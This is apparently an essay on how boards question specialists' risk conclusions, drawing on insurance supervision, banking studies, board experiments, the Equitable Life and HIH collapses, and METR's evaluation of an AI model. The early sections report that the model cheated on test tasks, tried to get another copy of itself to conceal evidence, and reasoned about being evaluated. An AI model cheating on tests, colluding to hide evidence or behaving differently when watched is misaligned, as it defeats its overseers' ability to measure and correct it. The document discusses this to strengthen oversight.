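Each way of handling an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success can overstate that ability, because the flaw the model exploited may exist only in that test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

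METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A board that saw only "11.3 hours, limit 40" would think it had plenty of room, even though the top of that estimate's confidence interval is at the limit. The test is also poorly suited to a limit this high. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and an entire day. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

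METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable when the main test fails, but a director should now ask who produced the other scores, whether anyone outside OpenAI has reproduced them, and whether the model might have jumped ahead of the trend.

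### Questions for laypeople and questions for specialists

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policy makers questions much like Goldman's tests, such as whose arguments make sense and what the experts' track records are. It describes these as everyday social judgements about whom to believe. A director can do somewhat more than make these judgements, because a company's specialists have to answer follow-up questions. A director needs no technical training to ask the questions in this table or to recognise a bad answer.

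| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Did you set the limit before you saw the results? | The limit moved after the tests |
| Did anyone who worked on this disagree, and can we speak to them? | The result was close but nobody dissented, or a manager answers for the dissenter |
| What result would have changed your conclusion? | The team can't name one |
| Which assumption would reverse the answer, and how far would it have to move? | Nobody has worked it out |
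| What did you plan to test but leave out? | The untested part is the part that worries the evaluators |
| How accurate were your last predictions? | Nobody kept a record |

The question about limits is the easiest to check because the limits are recorded in dated documents. A director can look at the changelog of an AI company's Framework, or at the risk limits that an insurer's board approved the year before. Answers to the question about dissent are less reliable. An employee who disagrees with her manager may not want to say so in front of him, so a director would learn more by talking to her alone.

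Specialists will eventually learn to expect these questions and prepare smooth answers. The board can partly guard against this by asking for the underlying document or calculation as well as the explanation.

Other questions are easy for a director to ask, but judging the answers takes technical knowledge. One is whether a test drew out everything the model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools, or that its safeguards made it refuse. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to a "railfree" version as well as the final one. It could also see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A lay director can ask whether the evaluators had similar access, but would struggle to judge whether they used it well.

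It is even harder to tell whether the model recognised the test. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Someone who knows what to look for has to read that reasoning to judge how much this affected the results.

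For these questions, a board needs help from someone who does not report to the evaluators. It could appoint a director who has run such tests, though theory can't show how much that would help. It could also hire an outside team that reports to the directors and has the same access as the company's own evaluators.

Without such help, directors could easily misread a fall in incidents, which most boards would see as progress. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would in some ways be more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether fewer incidents would mean real progress.

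## Experiments and statistical studies of boards and expert directors

In theory, laypeople can judge specialists by their incentives and by how well they answer critics. Some researchers have tested parts of this theory on boards made up of students, and others have compared banks and insurers whose directors or risk managers differ. In the experiments, outsiders often got truthful information from people who had a reason to hide it. The statistical results are less encouraging, because American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis.

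### Boards in the laboratory

Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, put undergraduate and MBA students on boards of seven. On most boards, three members were insiders and four were "watchdogs". In each round, a project was equally likely to be good or bad, and only the insiders saw a chip that showed which it was. The board then talked for up to two minutes and voted by private ballot.

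Each insider earned at least 90 cents if the project went ahead, whether it was good or bad, and at most 60 cents if it did not. A watchdog earned 70 cents from a good project, nothing from a bad one and 50 cents if the board rejected the project. The insiders therefore had a reason to approve every project, while the watchdogs had a reason to approve only the good ones. If an insider voted differently from the other insiders or from the majority, there was a 20% chance that all the insiders would pay a penalty.

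Insiders who act together do best by calling every project good. Watchdogs who expect this should ignore the insiders and reject every project, which earns the watchdogs 50 cents a round. If the insiders told the truth, the watchdogs would average 60 cents a round and the insiders would also do better. But the watchdogs could not check whether the insiders were telling the truth.

Boards made up entirely of insiders never rejected a bad project. When the researchers reshuffled the boards after every round, boards with four watchdogs made the right decision every time. The penalty for disagreement made little difference.

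Boards did worse when their members stayed together. In four of the five sessions with such boards, the insiders tried to deceive the watchdogs into accepting the first bad project, and they sometimes succeeded. Soon after such a deception, some groups of watchdogs also rejected good projects. Real directors serve together for years, so these boards are probably the better comparison, but five sessions is a very small sample.

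Gillette, Noe and Rebello compared four kinds of board in a follow-up, *Board structures around the world*, and paid the students more. The results below come from boards that the researchers reshuffled after each round. A board that approved everything would have been right about half the time.

| Board | Insiders | Watchdogs | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single board, watchdog majority | 3 | 4 | At least 93.3% |
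| Single board, one insider | 1 | 6 | At least 93.3% |
| Two-tier board | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| Single board, insider majority | 4 | 3 | 61.7% |

The board with one insider did about as well as the board with three, although in theory it should have rejected everything, because the insider had no fellow insider to deter him from lying. This is mildly encouraging for American AI developers, whose chief executive is often the only manager on the board.

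Boards with an insider majority tended to approve bad projects, while the two-tier boards were more likely than any of the single boards to turn down good ones. In the two-tier boards, the insiders voted first and, if they wanted the project, sent one representative to report the vote to the watchdogs and answer questions. The watchdogs may have been cautious because they could not talk to the other insiders. An outside council that hears about a model only from the head of research would be in much the same position.

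### Students in place of directors

The participants were students playing for a few dollars, so the results may not apply to directors. Gillette and colleagues reply that earlier market experiments found no qualitative difference between students and professionals, and that larger payments rarely change behaviour much in games that need little calculation. They also think the underlying problem is familiar, and compare it to that of a university committee deciding whether to promote someone on the advice of colleagues who are both experts in her field and her friends.

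This defence is reasonable but incomplete. A student who admitted that a project was bad gave up less than a dollar, while an executive who admits that a model is dangerous might give up a launch worth billions. The executive also has subordinates who may know the truth but depend on her for promotion. The students had no such hierarchy, so one insider could contradict another without risking his career.

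A bigger problem is that the insiders had seen the chip and knew for certain whether the project was good. An insurer's actuaries don't know how large next year's storm losses will be, and an AI company's evaluators may sincerely believe that a model lacks an ability they failed to draw out. The experiments show that outsiders can often get insiders to reveal what they know, but did not test whether outsiders can find an honest mistake.

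### Appointing a critic

Research on structured dissent addresses that problem more directly. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes an alternative plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans. An AI company's board could use the first method by asking one director to argue against a launch, and the second by asking that director to also argue for releasing the model to a few hundred vetted users instead.

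Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research found devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance compared with expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. The comparison is useful for boards because a presentation by the company's own specialists, followed by a vote, is such an approach. Schwenk (1989) pooled the existing studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to settle a dispute among researchers about which method works better.

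Not all participants in this research were students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the methods among fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Middle managers' experience is closer to that of directors, but these managers were still working on an exercise, with no company at risk.

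A critic may also help when the members of a group know different things. In experiments on "hidden profiles", each member has a different clue, and the group needs all of them to find the best option. Teams often fail to bring out and use what only one member knows, according to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment on whether devil's advocacy helps. Boards are prone to this problem because companies choose directors for their different backgrounds. At the imaginary Irish insurer, the ORSA improved because the former builder mentioned that storms raise building costs, when he could easily have assumed that the actuaries knew.

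Evidence from outside the laboratory is much less clear. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, covers disagreement among managers about a company's strategy. Four decades of research had not produced consistent findings, although the usual view is that such disagreement leads to better decisions and performance. Managers who disagree about strategy may be weighing the evidence, or they may be fighting over budgets. A board that appoints a critic for one decision avoids some of that conflict, but the critic still needs more information than the evaluators' slides provide.

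### Strong risk functions at American banks

The largest body of statistical evidence is about banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they gave each bank a score for the strength and independence of its risk management. The score combines six facts:

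- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They then measured each bank's "tail risk", its exposure to rare but large losses. For each year, they averaged the falls in the bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days. The average across all banks and years was 4.7%.

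Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period, a higher risk management score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This held after they controlled for each bank's permanent characteristics, so the result is not just due to some banks always being more cautious than others.

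But a bank's appetite for risk can change. After a bad year, its executives might both sell risky assets and promote the risk officer, and a study could then wrongly attribute the sale to the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk managers do restrain traders, but that changes in appetite also matter and that the two effects are very difficult to separate. Their additional statistical tests suggest that changes in appetite cannot explain the whole result.

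They also looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk management than the others over the following decade. This suggests that risk cultures persist, and that a bad experience does not reliably lead a company to build stronger controls.

The study is better evidence for the value of a powerful risk officer than for the value of a questioning board. Four of the six facts are about the officer. The other two are about the committee, but they do not show what its members asked, and even a committee that meets twelve times a year can accept every report.

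Banks with more independent directors from the financial industry tended to have weaker risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli interpret this as substitution, with banks building stronger controls when their directors lack expertise. An AI company might similarly appoint a well-known safety researcher to its board and then see less need for a powerful chief risk officer, even though the researcher would attend only a few meetings a year while the officer would be there every day.

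A board can also restrain risk by approving limits in advance, as insurers' boards do. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, examined banks whose boards adopted such practices after regulators intervened. These banks performed better and had lower tail risk. But regulators were pressing banks to change many things at once, so the limits may not fully explain these results.

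### Expert directors and bigger risks

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. This pattern is awkward for the many banking reformers who blamed the crisis on directors who did not understand finance.

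*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), an early draft of the study, covered 193 to 322 institutions a year between 2003 and 2008. Independent directors counted as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another kind of company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the institutions had no experts among their independent directors. JP Morgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors when the crisis began.

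In the draft, the link between expertise and risk was strongest at the larger institutions. Large banks with more experts held less capital to absorb losses, relative to their assets. But expertise did not help explain how much banks lent against property, one of the main sources of trouble. In the full sample, the link between expertise and poor share performance during the crisis disappeared once the analysis controlled for banks' property loans, mortgage-backed securities and deposit funding, though it remained among the large banks.

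### Why an expert might vote for more risk

Minton and colleagues suggest that expert directors may have understood shareholders' interests very well. Governments insure bank deposits and often rescue large banks, so shareholders get the gains from a risky strategy while others bear some of the losses.

Suppose shareholders have €10 million at stake in a bank (the numbers are invented). The bank can make a safe loan that earns €4 million for certain. It can also buy complex securities with an 80% chance of gaining €20 million and a 20% chance of losing €100 million. For everyone taken together, the securities lose €4 million on average:

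0.8 × €20 million − 0.2 × €100 million = −€4 million

But shareholders cannot lose more than the €10 million they have at stake, so the securities look very different to them:

0.8 × €20 million − 0.2 × €10 million = €14 million

The remaining €90 million of the possible loss falls on creditors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers. A director who understood the securities could see that shareholders would gain €10 million more on average from them than from the safe loan, while one who didn't might vote against them out of caution.

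Directors can use the same knowledge to make a bank safer. An expert may notice that the risk team has underestimated the chance of the €100 million loss, and Minton and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable board might be better at spotting and avoiding unsound bets. An expert may also correctly tell a risk team that it is too cautious. Good challenge can therefore increase or reduce risk, so researchers who measure only how much risk a bank took cannot judge how well its directors challenged the risk team.

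Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk but did not perform better. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Customers often own cooperative banks, so pressure from outside investors is a less obvious explanation than it would be at a listed bank. These banks also had two-tier boards, so the experts oversaw the managers and did not run the bank themselves.

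Directors' aims at the time also seem to matter. *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, a study of changes of chief executive at banks, found that independent directors from the financial industry generally encourage risk-taking, but are associated with less risk after a board has forced out its chief executive. A likely reason is that a bank in trouble needs stability, and experts know how to provide it. Expertise may thus make directors better at pursuing whatever aim they have, whether or not that aim is good.

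### Companies choose their experts

Companies do not appoint directors at random, which weakens all these results. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reason to recruit a director who used to trade them. If the bank then takes more risk, the plan may have caused both the appointment and the added risk.

In their draft, Minton and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions about cause and effect. Boards changed too little over six years to allow a comparison of each bank before and after it appointed experts. The researchers also had no instrument, meaning an outside event that gave some banks more experts for reasons unrelated to the banks' appetite for risk. In the 2012 version, they reject one alternative explanation, that powerful chief executives chose experts who would rubber-stamp risky strategies. But a whole board may favour risk and pick experts who agree, without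 pressure from the chief executive.

They also concede that risk-loving banks might have done even worse without their experts. The study suggests that appointing financial experts did not reliably protect banks in 2008, but it does not show that the experts made the banks fail.

### Insurers in Britain, Germany and elsewhere

Eling and Marek (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Risk Taking*, studied insurers in Britain and Germany. They treated the quality of governance as not directly observable, so they inferred it from executive pay, the monitoring of managers and company ownership, and related it to the risks in insurers' investments, products and finances. Higher pay and closer monitoring, including by more independent boards, were associated with lower risk.

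This finding is more favorable to boards than those of the banking studies, but it concerns independence more than expertise. Eling and Marek combined several features of governance into one factor, so it is hard to isolate the effect of an independent board. Their article also appeared before Solvency II took effect in 2016, so it cannot show whether the ORSA rules made directors more demanding.

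*Risk Governance in the Insurance Sector*, a study of insurers in several countries, found that formal structures for governing risk across a group reduced risk in a crisis and improved performance in better times. Because regulation was an important influence on which insurers adopted these structures, self-selection is less of a problem than in the American studies. But regulators that require such structures probably also supervise insurers more closely in other ways.

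### What counts as an expert on AI

The banking studies classified directors as experts based on their careers, without testing what they knew. A finance professor counted as an expert even if she had never examined a mortgage-backed security. A similar study of AI companies would presumably count former software executives as technology experts, though few of them have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

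Asking directors in a survey how well they understand AI doesn't solve this, because their answers measure confidence. Directors who know a little may rate themselves above those who know enough to see what they are missing. A test with right and wrong answers would be better, provided it covered what directors need to know.

| What a researcher could measure | Example | What a good result would mean |
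|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Directors rate their own understanding of AI | They feel comfortable discussing it |
| General AI literacy | Directors explain why a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently | They can follow a discussion of the company's products |
| Judgement of safety evidence | Directors find a planted flaw in a report on a model's biology tests | They might find a real one |

A director could have good general AI literacy and still be unable to judge safety evidence. She might know how companies train language models and use one every day, but not think to ask whether the evaluators gave the model enough attempts at each task. But a retired epidemiologist who had never used a chatbot might notice that a biology test left out the hardest step in growing a pathogen.

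### Applying the evidence to AI companies

No published study appears to have measured how well directors challenge conclusions about the safety of frontier models. A statistical study would be difficult. Ellul and Yerramilli had up to 16 years of data on each of 72 banks, and a crisis that hurt some banks far more than others. The Code's safety chapter is relevant to far fewer companies, so one unusual developer could reverse a study's result, and the legal duties behind the chapter are little more than a year old.

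The laboratory experiments are most relevant when managers know about a danger and would prefer that the directors didn't. If an AI company's evaluators have found that a model is above a dangerous tier, a majority of outside directors who can question several of them has a fair chance of finding out. The experiments are much less reassuring if the evaluators themselves have missed the danger, because then nobody at the meeting knows about it.

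The banking studies bear on the idea of requiring AI companies to appoint technical experts as directors, much as Solvency II requires insurers' boards to be collectively competent. A former AI researcher who joins the board and owns shares in the company may understand the evaluations better than any other director and still vote to launch a risky model, because she shares in the profits while outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Her expertise would improve the discussion, but the experience of banks in 2008 gives little reason to assume it would make the board more cautious.

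An experiment could test more directly how well directors challenge a risk report. Researchers could give groups of serving directors the same invented Model Report. About half of the copies would be sound and the rest would contain a flaw, such as too small a safety margin, so that a group could not get a perfect score by rejecting every report. Some groups would include a former evaluator, others would appoint a devil's advocate, and others would only hear a presentation from the company's specialists.

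## What supervisors and public inquiries found in insurers' boardrooms

Since 2015, supervisors reviewing insurers' ORSAs have repeatedly found that the procedures were well organised but directors played too small a part in them. The inquiries into two older disasters, Equitable Life in Britain and HIH in Australia, looked closely at why directors had not questioned actuarial conclusions that turned out to be badly wrong.

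### EIOPA's assessment of the first ORSAs

EIOPA (2017) published its assessment about a year and a half after Solvency II took effect. It used what 31 national supervisors from the EU's member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had observed by the end of 2016. EIOPA does not state how many insurers they had reviewed, and it mostly describes its findings with words such as "majority" and "some". The assessment therefore shows which faults supervisors noticed, but not how common each one was.

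Most insurers had set up working procedures in which risk managers, actuaries and other key staff took responsibility for the ORSA. But EIOPA wrote that directors "seem not to be fully involved" and so did not challenge crucial parts of the process. It thought this had affected the risk assessments and the choice of methods, including stress tests. It also found that most boards' strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA's results, and concluded that insurers were not yet meeting the relevant requirements in Article 45 and Guideline 2.

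Directors could have noticed several of the other faults without actuarial training. Some reports lacked the comparison Article 45 requires between the company's risks and the assumptions of the standard formula. Some insurers automatically relied on the formula to estimate their own capital needs. Risk assessments left out material risks, and many had no connection to the company's business model. In some groups, the parent company had designed one process for the whole group, and the subsidiaries' reports missed local risks.

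EIOPA asked insurers to involve their directors more in the companies' own risk assessments and to use the results in strategic decisions. It also wanted insurers to consider more risks, including ones they could not quantify, and to run better stress tests, for example by assuming that several major events happen at once.

Of the 31 supervisors, six had by then given insurers no feedback, either individually or publicly. Twenty-three had given feedback to individual insurers, 20 had given public feedback, and 18 had done both.

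A year later, EIOPA official Manuela Zweimueller presented the same findings to Irish actuaries in *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (Zweimueller, 2018). She advised insurers to involve the board throughout the assessment and to expect several rounds of work before it was good.

### Board challenge in reports and minutes

The Irish and British supervisors reviewed insurers' trial assessments before Solvency II took effect. The Central Bank of Ireland complained in a 2015 letter to chief executives, *Forward Looking Assessment of Own Risks*, that some Irish boards had acted merely as a "reviewer". It also criticised reports that an insurer's parent group had largely designed. The parent group's role may partly explain why those boards were passive, because directors who receive a finished method from head office have little left to direct.

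The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2015), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, found the trial ORSAs generally reasonable. But some internal documents contained too little evidence of the board's involvement, "particularly Board challenge", and many reports did not show how the findings had informed decisions. The PRA's examples of good evidence were a log of key decisions and a list of follow-up actions for named people. It also found that none of the reports contained enough evidence of appropriate stress testing.

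By 2021, the Central Bank of Ireland had a more favourable view. Its *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) reports that supervisors reviewed larger insurers' ORSA reports and found that the process was becoming a normal part of the business. Some insurers attached a record of the board's challenge and discussions, the actions that followed and the opinion of the head of actuarial function. Supervisors found this useful because it gave them a better sense of how the company used the ORSA.

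Reverse stress tests are meant to start from the failure of the business, but some in the same review used scenarios that threatened neither the Solvency Capital Requirement nor the lower Minimum Capital Requirement. The imaginary Irish insurer has €260 million of own funds and a Solvency Capital Requirement of €180 million, so it would have to lose more than €80 million to breach that requirement. If its risk team presented a €40 million loss as a reverse stress test, a director could expose the flaw by asking at what point the company fails.

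Few insurers had compared their past projections with what happened. When the Central Bank of Ireland did this for a sample of insurers, it found that they had tended to overestimate their future capital requirements and underestimate their own funds, perhaps because they expected more business and lower profit margins than they got. These errors were on the safe side, but boards could not have known that without making the comparison.

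The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *ERM Forum 2024* (2024) includes a Central Bank official's conference slides on the lessons of a thematic review. One lesson was that some insurers treated the ORSA as a stand-alone document, when it should be an output of their wider risk management. William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland publishes final insurance newsletter for 2025* reports on a 2025 review of Irish life insurers' operational resilience, their ability to keep working through disruptions. The review concluded that minutes should contain evidence of challenge, including "probing questions".

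The PRA has been concerned more specifically about optimism. *General Insurance firms*, a summary of the PRA's 2020 priorities by the law firm CMS, reports that assumptions were regularly over-optimistic and that boards had inadequate information when deciding how much to set aside for claims. According to PwC, the PRA still considered underwriting assumptions too optimistic in 2026 and wanted insurers to justify them against past experience. These findings concern British general insurance and were made after the UK had decided to leave the EU, but the problem is a basic one for any board that reviews an ORSA.

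Supervisors also learn little by asking boards whether they challenge the assessment. The Isle of Man is outside the EU, but its code for insurers requires boards to take an active part in the ORSA and challenge the results, much as EIOPA's guidelines do. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) reports that all 93 insurers that answered a questionnaire confirmed that their boards had steered, challenged and approved the assessment. Yet 29% of them, about 27 insurers, had run no reverse stress test, which the code requires, and 48% had not considered what extra capital they might need beyond the regulatory minimum.

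### Climate change, a risk with little data

Boards find it easier to question a forecast of next year's motor claims, for which the company has decades of data, than an estimate of losses from climate change in 2050. In 2021, EIOPA told supervisors that it expected insurers to assess whether climate change was a material risk for them. It expected insurers that found a material risk to examine at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming well above it.

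EIOPA checked the results in 2024, using a sample of insurers with about 85% of the European market but only 26% of its companies, so small insurers are underrepresented. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) reports that most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in the ORSA, a clear improvement on 2021, when most did not. Many quantified the effects, and a growing number linked them to specific management actions.

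Countries whose insurers had comparable exposures sometimes reported different results on whether climate risk was material. EIOPA did not think that differences in the insurers' risks fully explained this, and suspected that insurers used different thresholds or methods, or that some were less ambitious. Insurers complained of poor data, and many found it difficult to look beyond their usual planning period.

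Suppose two insurers each cover €2 billion of homes on similar coasts, and each expects rising seas to cost it €30 million. The first runs climate scenarios because it counts any risk above €20 million as material, while the second runs none because its threshold is €50 million. The second insurer's directors can challenge this without a climate model, but they need to know that the threshold is why no scenarios were run, and to ask who chose it.

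EIOPA's statement is only indirect evidence about boards, because it does not mention them. It suggests that insurers respond when a supervisor asks for a particular analysis. But directors at some of these insurers may have approved conclusions that depended more on the choice of method than on the risk.

### What a supervisor can see

Supervisors judge challenge mainly by its traces, each of which leaves something open.

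| Evidence | What a supervisor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | A director raised a point | Whether it was a good point, or one that staff had prepared for the record |
| A log of decisions and actions | Someone had to follow up | Whether the follow-up dealt with the risk |
| Two drafts with different assumptions | The specialists changed something | Whether a director prompted the change |
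| Past projections compared with results | The specialists' forecasts are reliable or biased | Whether the board ever looked at the comparison |
| A certificate signed by directors | The directors accept the ORSA | Whether they understood it |

Irish insurers must already submit a directors' certification with the ORSA, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Requirements*. The most useful evidence in the table is probably a changed assumption that a supervisor can trace to a question recorded in the minutes. Even this can mislead, because a risk team that wants to please its board could leave in an obvious error for the directors to find.

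A supervisor can find out more by talking to directors. If a non-executive can explain, without the risk officer's help, which assumption matters most and why she accepts it, she has probably done more than read the summary. According to EIOPA, some supervisors gave feedback on the first ORSAs at meetings with the board, which would be a natural time to ask. The supervisor still needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether the director asked the right question.

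### Equitable Life: a guarantee that seemed cheap

Equitable Life was a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. From the 1950s until 1988, it sold pension policies with a guaranteed minimum rate for converting savings into an annuity, a yearly income for life. It also paid a final bonus, which was not guaranteed. When interest rates fell in late 1993, the guaranteed rates were better than current annuity rates for a while, and from 1995 they stayed better. Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus of anyone who used the guarantee.

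In September 1998, Chris Headdon, the company's appointed actuary (the person with legal responsibility for its actuarial advice), explained the effect to the non-executive directors with an example. A policyholder has £100,000, of which £80,000 is guaranteed and £20,000 is final bonus. The guaranteed annuity rate is 10% and the current rate is 9%. The policyholder might expect 10% of £100,000, or £10,000 a year. Equitable instead reduces the bonus to £10,000:

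10% × (£80,000 + £10,000) = £9,000

That equals what the current rate would give on the full £100,000. Equitable accepted that it owed 10% on the guaranteed £80,000, so in this example the guarantee would be worth something only if the current rate fell below 8%.

Headdon, the actuary, told directors at a briefing that month that paying the guaranteed rates on full funds could cost about £1.5 billion, but that he expected to set aside only about £100 million. The board had to judge this technical conclusion, which depended on Equitable's legal right to cut the bonuses. If a court rejected that right, the cost could be 15 times the planned reserve. Directors could see this without understanding mortality tables, because Headdon had given them both figures.

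*Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, part of the report of Penrose's public inquiry, describes an earlier warning. In November 1993, Andrew Soundy, an actuary at the company, sent a memorandum to Roy Ranson, who was both chief executive and actuary. Soundy warned that policyholders might think the approach underhand, and proposed alternatives, but he did not persuade Ranson or Headdon. By September 1998, Headdon had made it plain that he expected actuarial staff to support the policy without question.

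Other signs were visible outside the actuarial department. Some financial advisers had been worried about Equitable since 1993. Policyholders had complained about the guarantees, and the company had settled with some of them before 1998. Its annual statements had shown policyholders the full value of their funds, though with a note about the guaranteed rates. In 1998 an adviser argued publicly that the cuts were inconsistent with the policy documents, and the press covered the story. The company's solicitors had given tentative warnings, which Penrose says the briefing simply recorded.

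The directors' formal approval had meant little. At the end of 1993, the board approved a bonus statement that included the special calculation for people who used the guarantee. Yet according to The Independent, Penrose accepted some non-executives' evidence that they had not known about the policy. In its account of the report, the newspaper also wrote that other directors revered the appointed actuary and left his decisions "totally unquestioned".

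In July 2000, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the cuts were unlawful. The ruling left Equitable with a liability of £1.5 billion, according to the government's summary of the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004). The board put the business up for sale, and Equitable closed to new customers in December 2000.

Penrose blamed the guarantees, but also Equitable's practice of allocating too much to policyholders for years and overpaying on maturing policies and other claims since 1987. He concluded that the board never fully understood the company's finances. A government statement in Hansard (2004) quotes him as finding that the board's information was too fragmented, its collective skills were inadequate, and it had no effective arrangements for anyone to examine actuarial reports in detail. The non-executives were also "wholly dependent" on the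 chief executive for actuarial input.

The non-executives replied that they had no actuarial skills and had relied on the auditors, the regulators and the Government Actuary's Department. This is a fairly good defence of them as individuals, but it also shows how weak the other checks were. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the regulators had been "passive, reactive, and complacent", and had let one man be both chief executive and appointed actuary for more than six years. The directors may have mistaken the regulators' silence for a second opinion. According to the Guernsey Financial Services Commission, Equitable later sued its former auditors and some of its former directors for negligence.

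### HIH: claims that had not arrived yet

HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it collapsed in March 2001 with debts of about A$5.3 billion. A Royal Commission under Justice Neville Owen found that the main cause was a failure to provide properly for future claims (Australian Treasury, *Report of the HIH Royal Commission*, 2003). The company's technical conclusion that it had set aside enough money was wrong by a very large amount.

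The error was easy to hide because much of HIH's business was "long-tail", meaning that claims can arrive years after the customer buys the policy. Suppose an insurer collects €100 million in premiums and estimates that the claims will cost €90 million. Ignoring expenses and investment income, it reports a profit of €10 million. The claims eventually cost €120 million, but most arrive several years later. If the insurer repeats this for five years, it reports €50 million in profit while building up a loss of €100 million. In the meantime, it can pay old claims with new premiums. According to the Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse*, HIH paid for past underpricing out of present income, a spiral that could not continue indefinitely.

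A director with no actuarial training could have asked the company to compare what it first set aside for each past year's policies with what those policies had cost so far. If the costs kept exceeding the amounts set aside, the reserves were too low, whatever method the actuaries used.

Credit ratings were easier to read but a weaker sign. Standard & Poor's cut HIH from AA– to A in February 1998, and to A– in January 1999, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*. It next cut the rating in November 2000, to BBB+, four months before HIH collapsed. A director who followed the ratings would have had reason to ask about reserves in 1998, but might reasonably have felt calmer in 1999.

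The HIH Royal Commission's findings suggest that the board was poorly placed to question management. The Independent's *Commission calls for criminal charges in HIH scandal* lists chief executive Ray Williams's domination of the boardroom among the causes that Owen identified. Owen also thought Williams might have withheld much of the bad news from the board, according to Insurance Journal's *HIH Report Cites Mismanagement as Cause of Collapse* (2003). The audit committee concentrated almost entirely on the accounts and did not look for wider risks. The Royal Commission thought the committee should have met more often without managers present.

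HIH's 1998 purchase of another insurer, FAI, added to the difficulty. FAI had used reinsurance contracts to report a profit instead of a significant loss, which made it look like a better purchase, according to PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003). Directors who relied on FAI's published profit were therefore misled about its finances.

Owen did not consider fraud the immediate cause of the collapse, but he referred 56 matters to the authorities. In a separate civil case, an appeal court upheld most of the findings against Williams and another former director, Rodney Adler, who had to pay almost A$8 million in compensation for breaching their duties. The inquiry also faulted the auditors, Arthur Andersen, for not fully examining the accounts. According to ANZSOG's *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2022), the inquiry found that the Australian supervisor could not have prevented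 the failure, but had missed how serious the situation was and reacted too slowly.

### Better documents, and perhaps better boards

Solvency II clearly changed what insurers write down. Companies across Europe now have ORSA policies, stress tests and, increasingly, climate scenarios, and some keep a detailed record of how the board challenged the assessment. It is harder to tell whether directors behave differently. EIOPA has not published a follow-up that measures board involvement as the 2017 assessment did, and nobody has compared similar insurers with and without the duties. Supervisors also became better at asking for evidence of challenge, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better record-keeping.

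The best sign of real change is how insurers use the results. In 2017, EIOPA found that most boards' strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA. In 2025, it found that insurers increasingly considered the climate risk results in such decisions, though this was still limited in parts of the market. The later finding covers only one risk and mostly larger companies, so the two findings do not establish a trend.

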